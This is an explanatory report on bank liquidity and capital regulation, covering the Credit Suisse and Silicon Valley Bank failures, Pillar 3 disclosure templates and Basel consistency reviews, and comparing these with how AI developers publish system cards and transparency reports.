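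In December 2022, Credit Suisse came close several times to borrowing from the Swiss National Bank, which would have improved its LCR, but decided against it because clients might take the news as a sign of trouble. FINMA saw the same problem with the buffer of liquid assets, because a bank that announces it is drawing on the buffer may lose more clients.

FINMA still credits the large buffer with giving the bank more time. It is judging its own supervision here, but the dates support its claim. More than five months passed between the first run and the rescue, and during that time FINMA pushed the bank to prepare documents for a buyer. Those documents helped UBS complete the takeover talks within five days.

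### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Neither the LCR nor the NSFR applied to it. In 2019 US regulators had exempted banks of its size unless they relied on at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding (money from sources other than ordinary retail customers). The bank reached that threshold in December 2022 but would have had until late 2023 to comply with a reduced LCR, which counts only 70% of the assumed outflows.

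The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank and estimated what the ratios would have been. Finadium reported a separate estimate that the Yale Program on Financial Stability made from the bank's public accounts.

| Estimate | End of December 2022 | End of February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Full LCR, Federal Reserve | 90.8% | 82.6% |
| Reduced LCR, Federal Reserve | 103.1% | 102.5% |
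| Full LCR, Yale, as reported by Finadium | 75% | none |

Ten days before it collapsed, Silicon Valley Bank would have failed the full liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) but passed the reduced one. By the Federal Reserve's monthly figures, its full LCR would have been below 100% at every month-end from March 2022 onwards, with a low of 73.2% that September. The two estimates for December differ by about 16 percentage points, so outsiders could detect the shortfall from public accounts but could not measure it precisely.

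It is less clear whether the full LCR would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve put the February shortfall at about $14 billion, which implies an assumed net outflow of roughly $80 billion over 30 days. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March alone, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. If the bank had just met the full requirement, its liquid assets would have covered a little over half of the combined $140 billion. The better argument for the LCR is that the bank would have had to publish it every quarter. Its managers might then have sold bonds or raised money much earlier, as the Federal Reserve suggests, and the run might not have started.

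The NSFR would have given no warning at Silicon Valley Bank, since the Federal Reserve estimates that the bank's ratio was above 100%. This is probably because the NSFR's weights require little stable funding for a government bond, even if it has ten years to run and rising interest rates have cut its price. Silicon Valley Bank had many such long-dated bonds. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital, and depositors panicked.

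The bank's reported capital ratio also left out part of the problem. Its CET1 ratio was 12.1% at the end of 2022, but US rules let it exclude unrealised losses on bonds that it might sell. Including them would have reduced the ratio to 10.4%, still far above the minimum. Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Senate that the bank's precarious condition was obvious from its regulatory filings, without any LCR or stress test (Kupiec, 2023). That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, but if he is right, the useful figures were already public and nobody was obliged to act on them.

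### What has changed since 2023

In its October 2023 review of the turmoil, the Basel Committee blamed the banks' risk management and governance first, then weak supervision. It proposed no change to the standards but promised to examine whether the liquidity rules had worked as intended. Esho and colleagues (2025) list much the same lessons and add that bank runs have become faster.

The outflow rates in the Basel standard have not changed. In March 2026 the Basel Committee's oversight body endorsed targeted reviews of the rules for cryptoassets and for the most systemically important banks (*Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). In May the Basel Committee (2026) considered updating its principles on liquidity risk, which guide how banks manage that risk but don't set the LCR's outflow rates. The LCR consultation that the Committee agreed to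 in November concerns technical amendments.

Individual countries have moved faster, and in different directions. Since January 2024, Switzerland has required its systemically important banks to hold liquid assets against risks the LCR omits, such as payments due within the day. Bautzer (2026) reported in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* that a coming US revision of the LCR would include the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral. This could make banks less reluctant to borrow there, but it could also raise reported ratios without any bank holding more cash.

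Part of the reason for caution is that assuming faster withdrawals would reduce lending. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had withdrawn or were about to withdraw around 85% of its deposits in two days. If the rules assumed that rate for all 1,600 of the example bank's deposits, it would need liquid assets of 1,330. The bank would be very safe, but only 370 of its 1,700 in total assets would be left for lending. Governments instead rely on deposit insurance and central bank loans for the worst runs, and use the LCR to cover milder ones.

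FINMA wants something much narrower, a review of the LCR's outflow rates for deposits above CHF 1.5 million, which left Credit Suisse much faster than those rates implied. Raising them would cost an ordinary retail bank little, because few of its customers have that much in their accounts.

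## Standard disclosure templates for banks, and what AI developers publish

Depositors and investors can't inspect a bank's books as a supervisor can, so they depend on what the bank publishes. Pillar 3 of the Basel framework prescribes these disclosures through 82 templates, of which 15 call for text alone and 67 for figures or a mixture of the two. AI developers also publish long documents, but each largely decides for itself what to include.

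### The main banking templates

The most widely used template is KM1, the key metrics table. Under the Basel Committee's *Disclosure requirements* (2026), every internationally active bank completes it each quarter. It lists on one sheet the bank's capital, leverage and liquidity ratios, and the amounts used to calculate them, for the latest quarter and the four before it. If the invented bank with 100 in assets used its internal model and the full output floor applied, part of its KM1 would look like this.

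| Row | Metric | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CET1 capital | 5 |
| 4 | Total RWA | 37.7 |
| 4a | Total RWA before the output floor | 32 |
| 5 | CET1 ratio | 13.3% |
| 5b | CET1 ratio before the output floor | 15.6% |
| 12 | CET1 left after meeting all the minimums | 5.3% |
| 14 | Leverage ratio | 5% |

Comparing CET1 ratios alone doesn't show how much capital banks have left for their buffers, so row 12 reports that amount. The bank's 13.3% is 8.8 points above the CET1 minimum, but only 5.3 points remain for the buffers because it has no AT1 or Tier 2. A reader can get the 5.3 figure from the table without knowing the rule.

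OV1 breaks down risk-weighted assets by source, such as credit, market and operational risk, and shows the previous quarter's figure next to each. It also gives the percentage at which the bank applies the output floor and the amount the floor adds, which here is 5.7.

Two further templates show the effect of a bank's models. In CMS1, which is quarterly, the invented bank would enter 20 for the company loans it models, 12 for everything else, 32 for the total, and 52 for the total under standard weights alone. CMS2 makes the same comparison twice a year for each type of borrower, so an analyst could see that the whole gap comes from company loans, which count for 20 under the model and 40 under the standard weights. Banks have to explain the main reasons for such gaps, but the explanation is their own, so the analyst still has to judge whether the model is right.

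The leverage template, LR2, lists the parts of a bank's total exposure. It also guards against window dressing, because a bank can easily shrink its lending against securities for a few days. For this lending, the bank must report both the quarter-end amount and the average of the daily amounts over the quarter, along with a second leverage ratio that uses the average.

The liquidity template, LIQ1, shows each kind of deposit at its full balance and again after applying the assumed outflow rate. The bank in the liquidity example would report 500 in less stable deposits and an outflow of 50. An outsider can work out the 10% rate from those figures and, if they think it is too low, recalculate the LCR with a higher one.

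LIQ1 figures are averages of daily observations over the quarter, which hides brief shortfalls. If a bank's assumed outflow is always 100, and it holds liquid assets of 150 for 60 days and then 90 for the last 30, it would report an LCR of 130% for the quarter even though its LCR was 90% at the end. Quarterly publication is also slow compared with the run on Credit Suisse in March 2023, which took a week.

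### Fixed and flexible formats, and sign-off

All five quarterly templates above have a fixed format. A bank may add rows for extra detail and delete rows that don't apply to it, but it may not renumber the others, so row 5 of KM1 is the CET1 ratio in every bank's disclosure. In a flexible template, the bank may choose its own presentation if it gives a similar level of detail. UK Finance (2026), which lobbies for British banks, counted 36 flexible templates among the 67 that contain figures. More than half of the templates with figures therefore can't be compared automatically between banks, although the headline ratios can.

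Banks may also omit figures they consider immaterial and, in exceptional cases, figures that would reveal confidential information. They must state that they have done so and why.

The fixed templates are linked. Total RWA in KM1 must equal the total in OV1, and CET1 in KM1 must equal a particular line in CC1, which sets out the composition of capital. Another template, CC2, connects that composition to the bank's published balance sheet. An analyst can therefore trace the numerator of the capital ratio back to the accounts, and a mistake in one place tends to show up as a mismatch in another.

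The Basel standard does not require an outside auditor to approve a Pillar 3 report. The bank must put the figures through the same internal checks as the management commentary in its financial report, which normally gets a lighter review than the accounts. The board approves a disclosure policy, and at least one senior officer attests in writing that the bank followed the policy's controls. A supervisor with the bank's internal data can challenge the reported figures.

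### A completed KM1

Ikano Bank, a Swedish consumer bank, published the following figures for June 2021 on the EU's version of KM1. Amounts are in billions of kronor, rounded from figures the bank gave to the nearest krona.

| | Jun 2021 | Mar 2021 | Dec 2020 | Sep 2020 | Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET1 (row 1) | 5.42 | 5.45 | 5.58 | 5.66 | 5.70 |
| Total capital (row 3) | 9.97 | 5.45 | 5.58 | 6.46 | 6.55 |
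| Risk-weighted assets (row 4) | 32.28 | 31.77 | 31.78 | 33.04 | 33.34 |
| CET1 ratio (row 5) | 16.8% | 17.2% | 17.6% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Total capital ratio (row 7) | 30.9% | 17.2% | 17.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Extra capital requirement (row EU 7a) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Over the year, Ikano's CET1 capital fell by about 5% and its risk-weighted assets by about 3%, so its CET1 ratio fell slightly. Tier 1 capital, in row 2, equals CET1 in every quarter because the bank had no AT1. The EU kept the Basel row numbering but added row EU 7a for the extra requirement that a supervisor sets for an individual bank. Together with the 8% minimum, this brought Ikano's total capital requirement to 12.5% of risk-weighted assets before buffers.

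The total capital ratio is harder to interpret because it rose from 17.2% to 30.9% in three months while the CET1 ratio fell. Subtracting Tier 1 capital from total capital gives 4.6 billion kronor of Tier 2 capital in June and none in the previous two quarters. The ratios in every column match the reported amounts, so recalculating them doesn't show whether the bank took on a very large subordinated loan or entered a wrong amount. A reader could look for an explanation in the commentary that banks are supposed to provide with KM1, and compare the amount with the template for the composition of capital. The format makes odd numbers easy to notice and gives readers somewhere to check them, though it can't guarantee that they are right.

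### Whether outsiders use the figures

UK Finance reports that its members' Pillar 3 pages get very little traffic, partly because annual reports and quarterly statements repeat much of the information. Most users look at a few main tables, and rating agencies that need more can ask the bank for a spreadsheet. The association was arguing against a costly new requirement when it wrote this, so it had reason to play down demand. Website traffic is also a poor measure of influence, because one analyst at a rating agency may download a report and thousands of investors may then rely on the rating.

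Research on share prices gives some support to the idea that markets respond to standardised figures, though the clearest results concern stress tests. In *Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests* (2017), Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found unusually large price movements and heavier trading in banks' shares when the Federal Reserve released its results. The Federal Reserve calculates those results itself with one method and publishes them for all the banks at once. Each bank prepares its own Pillar 3 report and usually publishes it on the same day as its earnings, so the market's reactions to the two are hard to separate.

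*A Tale of Two Supervisors* (Bischof, Daske, Elfers and colleagues, 2022) compares banks' risk disclosures under accounting rules and Pillar 3, which required nearly the same information but came into force at different times and under different enforcers. Banks disclosed substantially more once Pillar 3 applied, although the accounting rules should already have produced much of that information. If this finding is right, a standard form does little unless the body that requires it has power over the company that fills it in, and bank supervisors have a great deal of that power.

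### Moving the figures out of PDFs

Most banks publish Pillar 3 reports only as PDFs, which makes the data hard to collect and compare, according to the Basel Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* (2025). The Committee proposes that banks publish at least 60 of the 67 templates that contain figures in a format software can read directly, free of charge and without a login. Each figure would carry a standard code. National supervisors would decide whether to have each bank host its own data or to run a central database. The proposed start date is 1 January 2029, according to UK Finance.

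The banking industry is divided on this. GFMA, a global association of financial firms, joined two other international bodies in supporting the aim and the phased approach, provided countries apply the standard consistently. UK Finance opposed it, estimating that it would probably cost larger banks millions of pounds each. It argued that AI tools combined with ordinary programming already extract figures from PDFs well, and will do it better by 2029. This is plausible for a well-organised table, but a published code would also remove the need to guess which figure is which. UK Finance also noted that boards approve the PDF, so it is unclear which version would count if the data file differed.

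The strongest objection to the Basel Committee's proposal came from several users of the data, who said that they can already match the fields between PDFs and that their real problem is countries defining the same item differently. The Committee concedes that its proposal would not change this, so total risk-weighted assets would have the same code in every country even where national rules define it differently. In May 2026 the Committee discussed the responses and promised an update on the final version later in the year.

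The European Union has gone further. In January 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA) opened a central Pillar 3 data hub, where users can compare banks, look at different dates and download the data in bulk (EBA 2026). For reports dated March 2026 onwards, banks have to submit to the hub before they publish anywhere else, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Pillar 3 Data Hub*. Small and simple banks won't have to prepare these disclosures, because the EBA will calculate them from data the banks already send to their supervisors. It can do this only because supervisors collect that data in a common form. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the EBA opened a discussion of the method in June.

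### What AI developers publish

The most detailed public document about an AI model is usually its system card, which the developer releases with the model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. Cards can be well over a hundred pages long. The developer decides which tests to include and how to present them, and may change both with the next model. Safety frameworks cover the developer's general policy rather than a particular model.

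California's SB 53 makes part of this compulsory. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The law lists topics but doesn't prescribe units, tests or a layout, so two companies can comply without publishing any comparable results. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information removed, give a reason, and keep the full version for five years.

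New York's RAISE Act creates similar duties and sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The department also regulates the state's banks, so the office could draw on that experience if it wanted to turn the list of topics into a standard form.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a model report for each of the most capable models. In it, the developer explains to the European Commission's AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, and only to the extent that publishing it helps to assess or reduce serious risks. The reports may therefore contain better evidence than system cards do, but investors and competitors can't see that evidence or react to it.

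The AI Act's public summary of a model's training data also has fixed fields. In the AI Office's template, developers tick a range for the amount of text they used, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two developers in that range could differ by a factor of 10,000, so the field is of little use for comparison. The amount of training text also doesn't show how safe a model is.

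The Hiroshima Process report is voluntary and comes from a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the reporting system. Every participant answers the same questions, mostly in free text, on topics such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

| Document | Fixed fields? | Public? | Who checks it? |
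|---|---|---|---|
| KM1 template (banks) | Yes | Yes | Bank supervisor |
| System card | No | Yes | Nobody has to; some developers invite outside testers |
| Safety framework | No, though laws list topics | Yes | California's Attorney General can act on breaches |
| SB 53 transparency report | Listed topics, free form | Yes, with removals | Attorney General, after publication |
| RAISE Act publications | Listed topics, free form | Yes, with removals | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
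| EU model report | Listed topics, free form | At most a summary | AI Office |
| EU training-data summary | Yes, with broad ranges and text | Yes | AI Office |
| Hiroshima Process report | Same questions, mostly free text | Yes | Nobody |

### Two system cards in one table

A common table could still be possible if developers chose to run similar tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's for GPT-5 are a fair pair to compare, because the companies released them less than three months apart in 2025 and were both especially concerned about biological weapons. The table covers only that risk.

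| | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Trial with people planning how to acquire a weapon; question sets | Question sets on planning and laboratory problems | Partly |
| Conditions | Up to two days; one group had the model without its safeguards, the other only the internet | Versions of the model that don't refuse dangerous questions | Partly |
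| Results | Average score of 63% with the model, 25% without | Share of correct answers on each set, some beside experts' scores | No |
| Safeguards | Classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen | A fast classifier followed by a second model that checks flagged exchanges; account bans | In kind only |
| Company's conclusion | Stricter protection as a precaution | Stricter protection as a precaution | In words |

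The percentages in the results row measure different things. Anthropic's 63% is a grade for plans that people wrote with the model's help, while OpenAI's percentages are the share of answers that were correct. They can't be compared directly, and neither card provides a way to convert one into the other.

Both companies used a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, so scores on those questions are the best candidate for a shared figure. To compare the scores, a reader would still need to know that the companies used the same questions, scoring and number of attempts. Whether anyone could reproduce the scores is a separate question.

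The conclusions look most alike. Both companies decided that they could not rule out their models giving serious help to people without specialist training, and both added protection. But Anthropic used its own scale of safety levels and OpenAI used its own scale of capability levels, so a reader can't tell which model came closer to a limit, or whether one company would have put the other's model in the same category. A reader can make the equivalent comparison between two banks by looking at row 5 of KM1.

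### An index of what companies disclose

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies on what they make public. In its 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues checked 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators, including whether a company discloses the sources of its training data, the computation it used, its risk evaluations, and how people use the model. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. Some companies prepared a report for the researchers, who collected public information on the others.

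The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had also revised the indicators, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, with xAI and Midjourney last at 14. Different scorers should give a company nearly the same score, because most indicators depend only on whether a specific piece of information is public, which outsiders can check.

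However, the index gives no credit for good results, so a developer that published a frank account of a dangerous model would score higher than one that kept quiet about a harmless one. The scores also depend heavily on subjects that system cards mostly leave out, such as the origin of the training data and what happens after release. This helps explain why companies that publish some of the longest cards rank in the middle.

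## How regulators check that ratios mean the same thing

A 13% CET1 ratio in one country's KM1 template means the same as 13% in another's only if both countries wrote the same rules and both banks measured risk the same way. Either condition can fail without anyone breaking a rule, so in 2012 the Basel Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to check both. Officials from other countries compare a member's banking rules with the Basel text, and supervisors test whether different banks give the same assets the same risk weight.

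### Reviewing a country's rules

The Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes how a country review works. The country first assesses itself. A senior official from another member then leads a team of about six experts, all independent of the country, who compare its rules on risk-weighted assets with the Basel standard line by line. Two experts cover each part. One lists everything that isn't clearly compliant, and the other removes differences that are only in wording. The review takes about a year. The Committee approves the report by consensus. The country can comment but takes no part in the decision.

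For each deviation that remains, the team estimates the effect on the reported ratios of a sample of banks, which normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. For example, in 2014 the EU introduced a rule that lets banks multiply the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized companies by 0.7619, which the Basel text doesn't allow. Suppose such loans account for 20 of the invented bank's 52 in risk-weighted assets. Under the EU rule they count as 15.2, so the total falls to 47.2 and the capital ratio rises from 9.6% to 10.6%, just above the 10.5% at which limits on the bank's payouts end. The factor was set at 8 divided by 10.5 to cancel the conservation buffer on these loans.

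The team can't always measure each deviation separately and add up the effects, because the output floor may hide them. Suppose a country's rules contain two lenient standard weights, and a bank there has risk-weighted assets of 32 by its models and 40 by the local standard weights. The floor is 72.5% of 40, or 29, which is below 32, so it has no effect. Correcting either weight alone raises the standard total to 44 and the floor to 31.9, still below 32. Correcting both raises the total to 48 and the floor to 34.8, which is above 32, so the bank's ratio falls. The Basel Committee therefore tells its teams to remove all the deviations at once when they assess the overall effect.

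Some deviations, such as weak rules on who inside a bank oversees its models, have no calculable effect on a ratio, so the team judges them by experience. These deviations can lower a grade but not raise it. Rules stricter than the Basel standard don't make up for lenient ones elsewhere. The team then grades each part of the rules and the rules as a whole.

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition between countries |
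|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The handbook sets no numerical threshold between a limited effect and a significant one. Two teams could calculate the same one-point effect and choose different grades, so a separate group of three or four reviewers compares each draft with earlier reports. In 2025 the Committee softened the name of the third grade, which had been "materially non-compliant".

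The team grades a country's regulations but doesn't check whether banks follow them. It also doesn't grade choices that the Basel standard leaves to national authorities, so a review could find two countries' rules compliant even though the invented bank's ratio was 9.6% in the one that uses credit ratings and 13.2% in the one that doesn't. The current round leaves out the definition of capital, which earlier teams reviewed between 2012 and 2016.

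Countries can improve their grade during the review by correcting rules before a cut-off date. A finance ministry or central bank that wants stricter rules can use that deadline against domestic opponents. This may be the programme's most useful effect, since the Committee can't fine anyone.

### The EU's grade in 2014

In 2014 Mark Zelmer, a senior Canadian supervisor, led the review of the nine EU countries then on the Committee. His six experts came from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. Their sample of 20 banks included all 14 EU banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The European Banking Authority ran the calculations and gave the team only summary figures, to keep the banks anonymous. The team accepted the quality of the data in good faith.

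The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) divided the EU's rules into 14 parts and graded eight compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant.

- **Small companies.** Among banks using internal models, the 0.7619 factor significantly overstated the CET1 ratios of three banks in the sample, and its effect on two more was close to severe.
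- **Government bonds.** Banks with internal models could leave government debt out of them permanently and use the standard weight, often 0%. A model would usually give a small positive weight. The effect was significant for four banks and moderate for one.
- **Derivatives.** A bank loses money on a derivative when the other party becomes less creditworthy, and Basel III requires capital against that risk. The EU exempted trades with pension funds, many governments and many non-financial companies, which raised the banks' reported ratios materially. This was the part graded non-compliant.

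The European Union's overall grade was materially non-compliant, the lowest the Basel Committee had given a member up to then, as Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards* reported. The United States received "largely compliant" the same day, although two of its 13 parts were materially non-compliant, according to the Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded by the Basel Committee*. Both results fit the handbook's present guidance that the overall grade should be at most one step above the worst part's grade. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* urged the European Central Bank to act in the short term and legislators to change the law later.

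The EU had reacted angrily to a preliminary version of these findings. Michel Barnier, then its financial services commissioner, said they were not "supported by rigorous evidence", according to Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*. The European Commission, the EBA and the ECB replied more carefully to the 2014 report. They called most of its estimates a fair approximation, and argued that it made little sense to change the derivatives rule while the Committee was rewriting its own. Barnier's successor, Jonathan Hill, pointed out that the EU applied standards designed for large international banks to all of its 8,000 banks, as Agence Europe's *Irritation at European Parliament over Basel Committee criticisms* reported. That fairly describes the EU's burden, but it doesn't explain why the largest banks needed the exemptions.

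The EU also replied that all the banks in the sample remained well capitalised after the team corrected their ratios. This is a good answer to the worry that the banks would fail, but an investor comparing a French bank with a Canadian one still doesn't know how much of the French ratio comes from the exemptions.

The EU's rules split a large mortgage in two, with a 35% weight for the part up to 80% of the property's value and 100% for the rest. The team called this a material departure from the Committee's standard, because the bank itself was lending the part that was supposed to be a safety margin. The Committee later moved its standard towards the EU's approach. The final version of 2017 allows countries to split mortgages, though the low weight covers only the part up to 55% of the property's value.

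The grade had less effect on the EU's own law. The small-company factor was due for review by 2017, and the EU has kept it in modified form, along with the derivatives exemptions. The domestic politics of lending to small firms evidently outweighed a public grade from foreign regulators.

### Giving many banks the same borrowers

A review of a country's rules can't show whether banks that follow them measure risk the same way. Comparing published ratios can't either, because a bank with low risk weights may have safe customers. Supervisors address this with a hypothetical portfolio exercise, in which many banks rate the same assets, so differences between their customers don't affect the results. Common tests of AI models by public institutes do the reverse, applying the same test to different models.

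In the Basel Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions rated the same list of governments, big banks and big companies. For each borrower, the banks reported their estimates of probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD), which go into the risk-weight formula. Supervisors then visited 12 of the banks to find out why the estimates differed.

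The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. Their estimates were closest for companies and furthest apart for governments. Such borrowers hardly ever default, so a bank has few losses from which to estimate either the probability of default or the loss given default (LGD), and even careful banks can reach different estimates from the same data. The lack of data affected LGD estimates for governments and banks most.

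The Basel Committee then calculated how these differences would affect a capital ratio. It started every bank at 10% and replaced the bank's own risk weights with the group median. It assumed that each bank's gap from the median on the test borrowers held for all its lending to governments, banks and companies, which made up about 40% of the banks' credit risk-weighted assets on average. The ratios of 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10%. The others moved by up to 2 points in either direction.

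A bank with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100 has a ratio of 10%. Its ratio would fall to 8% if the median weights raised those assets to 125, and rise to 12% if they cut them to about 83. Even a one-point gap can matter, because the limits on payouts change every 0.625 points. Ten of the 32 banks were more than a point away from the benchmark, so for nearly a third of the group the choice of model could matter as much as a real change in the bank's health.

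In the same study, the Committee used supervisors' data on more than 100 banks to estimate that up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. Among 67 of those banks, average risk weights for credit ran from 11% to 62%, so lending CHF 100 required CHF 0.88 of capital at the low end and CHF 4.96 at the high end. Under the first Basel accord, which had fixed weights and no models, the same banks' averages would still have ranged from 22% to 64%. A wide range therefore does not by itself show that banks are cheating.

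The three-quarters figure is an upper estimate, however. Nobody knows the true risk of the loans, so the Committee could see that two banks' weights differed but often couldn't tell which was right. The data were also from June 2012, and some banks told the visiting supervisors that they had since changed their models, in some cases because their own supervisor had followed up. The exercise may therefore have succeeded in narrowing the differences it measured.

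### Trading portfolios

Banks also use models to set capital against trading losses. In 2013 the usual measure was value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only one time in a hundred over a set period. In an exercise published that January, banks ran their models on 26 invented portfolios, mostly of simple products. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets for market risk in the trading book* (2013) reused some of these and added complex ones, covering 42 portfolios and 17 banks from nine jurisdictions.

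For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the banks' capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the average. The requirements typically varied more for more complex positions. They varied less when the banks combined many positions, because oddities in single positions mattered less. This is reassuring, since regulators set capital for the whole portfolio.

The banks' models also disagreed about how much combining positions reduces risk. A portfolio's total risk is lower than the sum of its parts because some positions gain when others lose. For the largest portfolio, the banks' estimates of this reduction ranged from 60% to 87%. If the separate risks added up to 100, one model would leave 40 to cover with capital and another only 13. When the Committee recalculated value at risk with the same length of data and two other shared settings, the spread between banks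 fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that each bank had calculated for the same positions.

The exercise also revealed a flaw in one of the safeguards. For a complex kind of credit trading, a separate charge acted as a floor under the model's result. That charge varied more than any other measure the banks calculated for these trades, because all the banks had used other internal models to work it out. The floor therefore didn't make the banks' results comparable.

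### From the tests to new limits

In December 2017 the Basel Committee described a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights at the peak of the financial crisis. The UK regulator quoted this remark in its consultation on the final Basel III rules, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Background and overview of proposals* (2022), and used the 2013 results to argue that such variation undermines confidence in banks.

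In 2017 the Committee agreed limits that closely follow the findings. Banks may no longer estimate LGD on loans to large companies and other banks, where they had the least data, and must instead use values set by the Committee. A PD estimate for a company can't be lower than 0.05%. The Committee also ended the use of internal models for operational risk. The output floor limits the total benefit banks get from their remaining models and, unlike the faulty trading floor, uses standard weights that banks can't choose. In trading, the Committee fixed more of the models' settings and ended their use for complex credit trades.

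If up to three quarters of the variation reflected real risk, these limits discard some information along with the noise by pushing all banks towards the same weights. The Basel Committee also warns that banks which all model risk in the same way could add to instability, since they might all sell the same assets at once. But the Committee had good reason to prefer fixed values for borrowers who rarely default. Disagreement over those borrowers had already been shown to move ratios by a percentage point or more, while a shared error is a danger only if the rules set the values badly.

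The Basel Committee can't yet say whether the limits worked. According to its *RCAP Thematic assessments*, countries have to implement the new rules fully before anyone can assess how consistent banks' results are.

### Three versions of the final rules

Basel Committee members had agreed to apply the final Basel III rules from 1 January 2023. The EU began applying them on 1 January 2025 but postponed the part on trading. The UK set a start date of 1 January 2027. In July 2023, US regulators proposed a version that would have ended the use of internal models for credit risk, but after heavy opposition from banks they did not adopt it in that form.

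The output floor shows how far the versions diverge. It reaches 72.5% in 2028 on the Committee's timetable, but not until 2030 in the EU and the UK, where it will be 65% in 2028. Until the end of 2032, the EU also lets banks use a 65% weight in the floor calculation for unrated companies whose estimated probability of default is no more than 0.5%. Suppose all of the invented bank's company loans qualify for this weight and the other rules are the same.

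| Rules applied in 2028 | Standard total | Floor | Official RWA | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel standard | 52 | 72.5%: 37.7 | 37.7 | 13.3% |
| EU timetable only | 52 | 65%: 33.8 | 33.8 | 14.8% |
| EU timetable and 65% weight | 38 | 65%: 24.7 | 32 (from the model) | 15.6% |

The bank gains 2.3 points without changing any of its loans. When banks rated the same borrowers in the 2013 study, even the outliers were within about 2 points of the 10% benchmark. The 2.3-point gap comes from law, so better models wouldn't remove it.

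When the new rules were close to adoption, *Basel uniformity fades as members defy dress code*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported warnings from senior bankers and former regulators that the rules might not make capital ratios comparable, one of their main aims. The temporary exceptions may also last. Risk.net has since reported that the French regulator wants permanent changes to the EU's floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting the push for lower requirements.

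Governments can favour a kind of lending without making banks' capital ratios much harder to compare. The EU and the UK both wanted to protect lending to small companies. The EU discounts the risk weights on these loans, so the discount is inside a bank's published ratio and readers have to separate it out. The UK removed the discount from the risk weights and instead lowered the individual requirement that the supervisor sets for each bank with many such loans, so a British bank's published ratio stays close to the Basel definition.

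The EU, the UK and the United States all require at least the Basel percentages for CET1, total capital and leverage, and each can ask for more. This gives them a common minimum in percentages, but the amounts of capital required are less comparable. For the invented bank, 8% of risk-weighted assets is 3.78 with the EU's small-company factor and 4.16 without it. The leverage minimum is more consistent across jurisdictions because it has no risk weights to adjust.

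These differences hardly affect whether a bank with a 15% ratio meets the minimum, as the EU's corrected figures showed in 2014. But they matter a good deal to an investor choosing between banks at 13% and 14.5%, who can't tell from the ratios which is better protected.

Reviewers will grade some of this when they assess the final rules. A country's longer transition counts as a deviation, and reviewers will measure its effect as of 1 January 2028. A country that hasn't published final rules for every part that applies to it by that date will be listed as non-compliant until it does.

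## How financial standards were met on paper only

A country can do well in the Basel Committee's reviews even if its supervisors rarely enforce its rules. Andrew Walter developed the idea of mock compliance, or adopting standards in form only, by studying East Asia after the financial crisis of 1997–98. The IMF and the rich countries blamed the crisis largely on weak financial regulation, and most governments in the region promised to adopt international standards for banks, company accounts and corporate governance (the rules on who controls a company's managers).

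### Why a government adopts a standard without enforcing it

Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, attributes paper compliance to the domestic burden of real compliance and the difficulty outsiders have in checking it. Stricter rules force banks to admit losses and companies to do without loans, and both feel the effect at once. The benefit, a more stable economy, comes later and helps everyone a little, so its supporters lobby less. A government that openly refuses the standard may have to pay investors more interest or may lose an IMF loan. If outsiders can't easily tell real compliance from paper compliance, the government can avoid trouble at home and abroad by adopting the standard and enforcing it loosely.

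Walter expects the gap between rules and behaviour to be widest where outside pressure to sign up is strong and banks would find it hard to comply. A deep crisis should widen the gap further, because it increases that pressure and leaves banks too weak to comply. The same reasoning would apply to a company that signs a voluntary commitment on AI.

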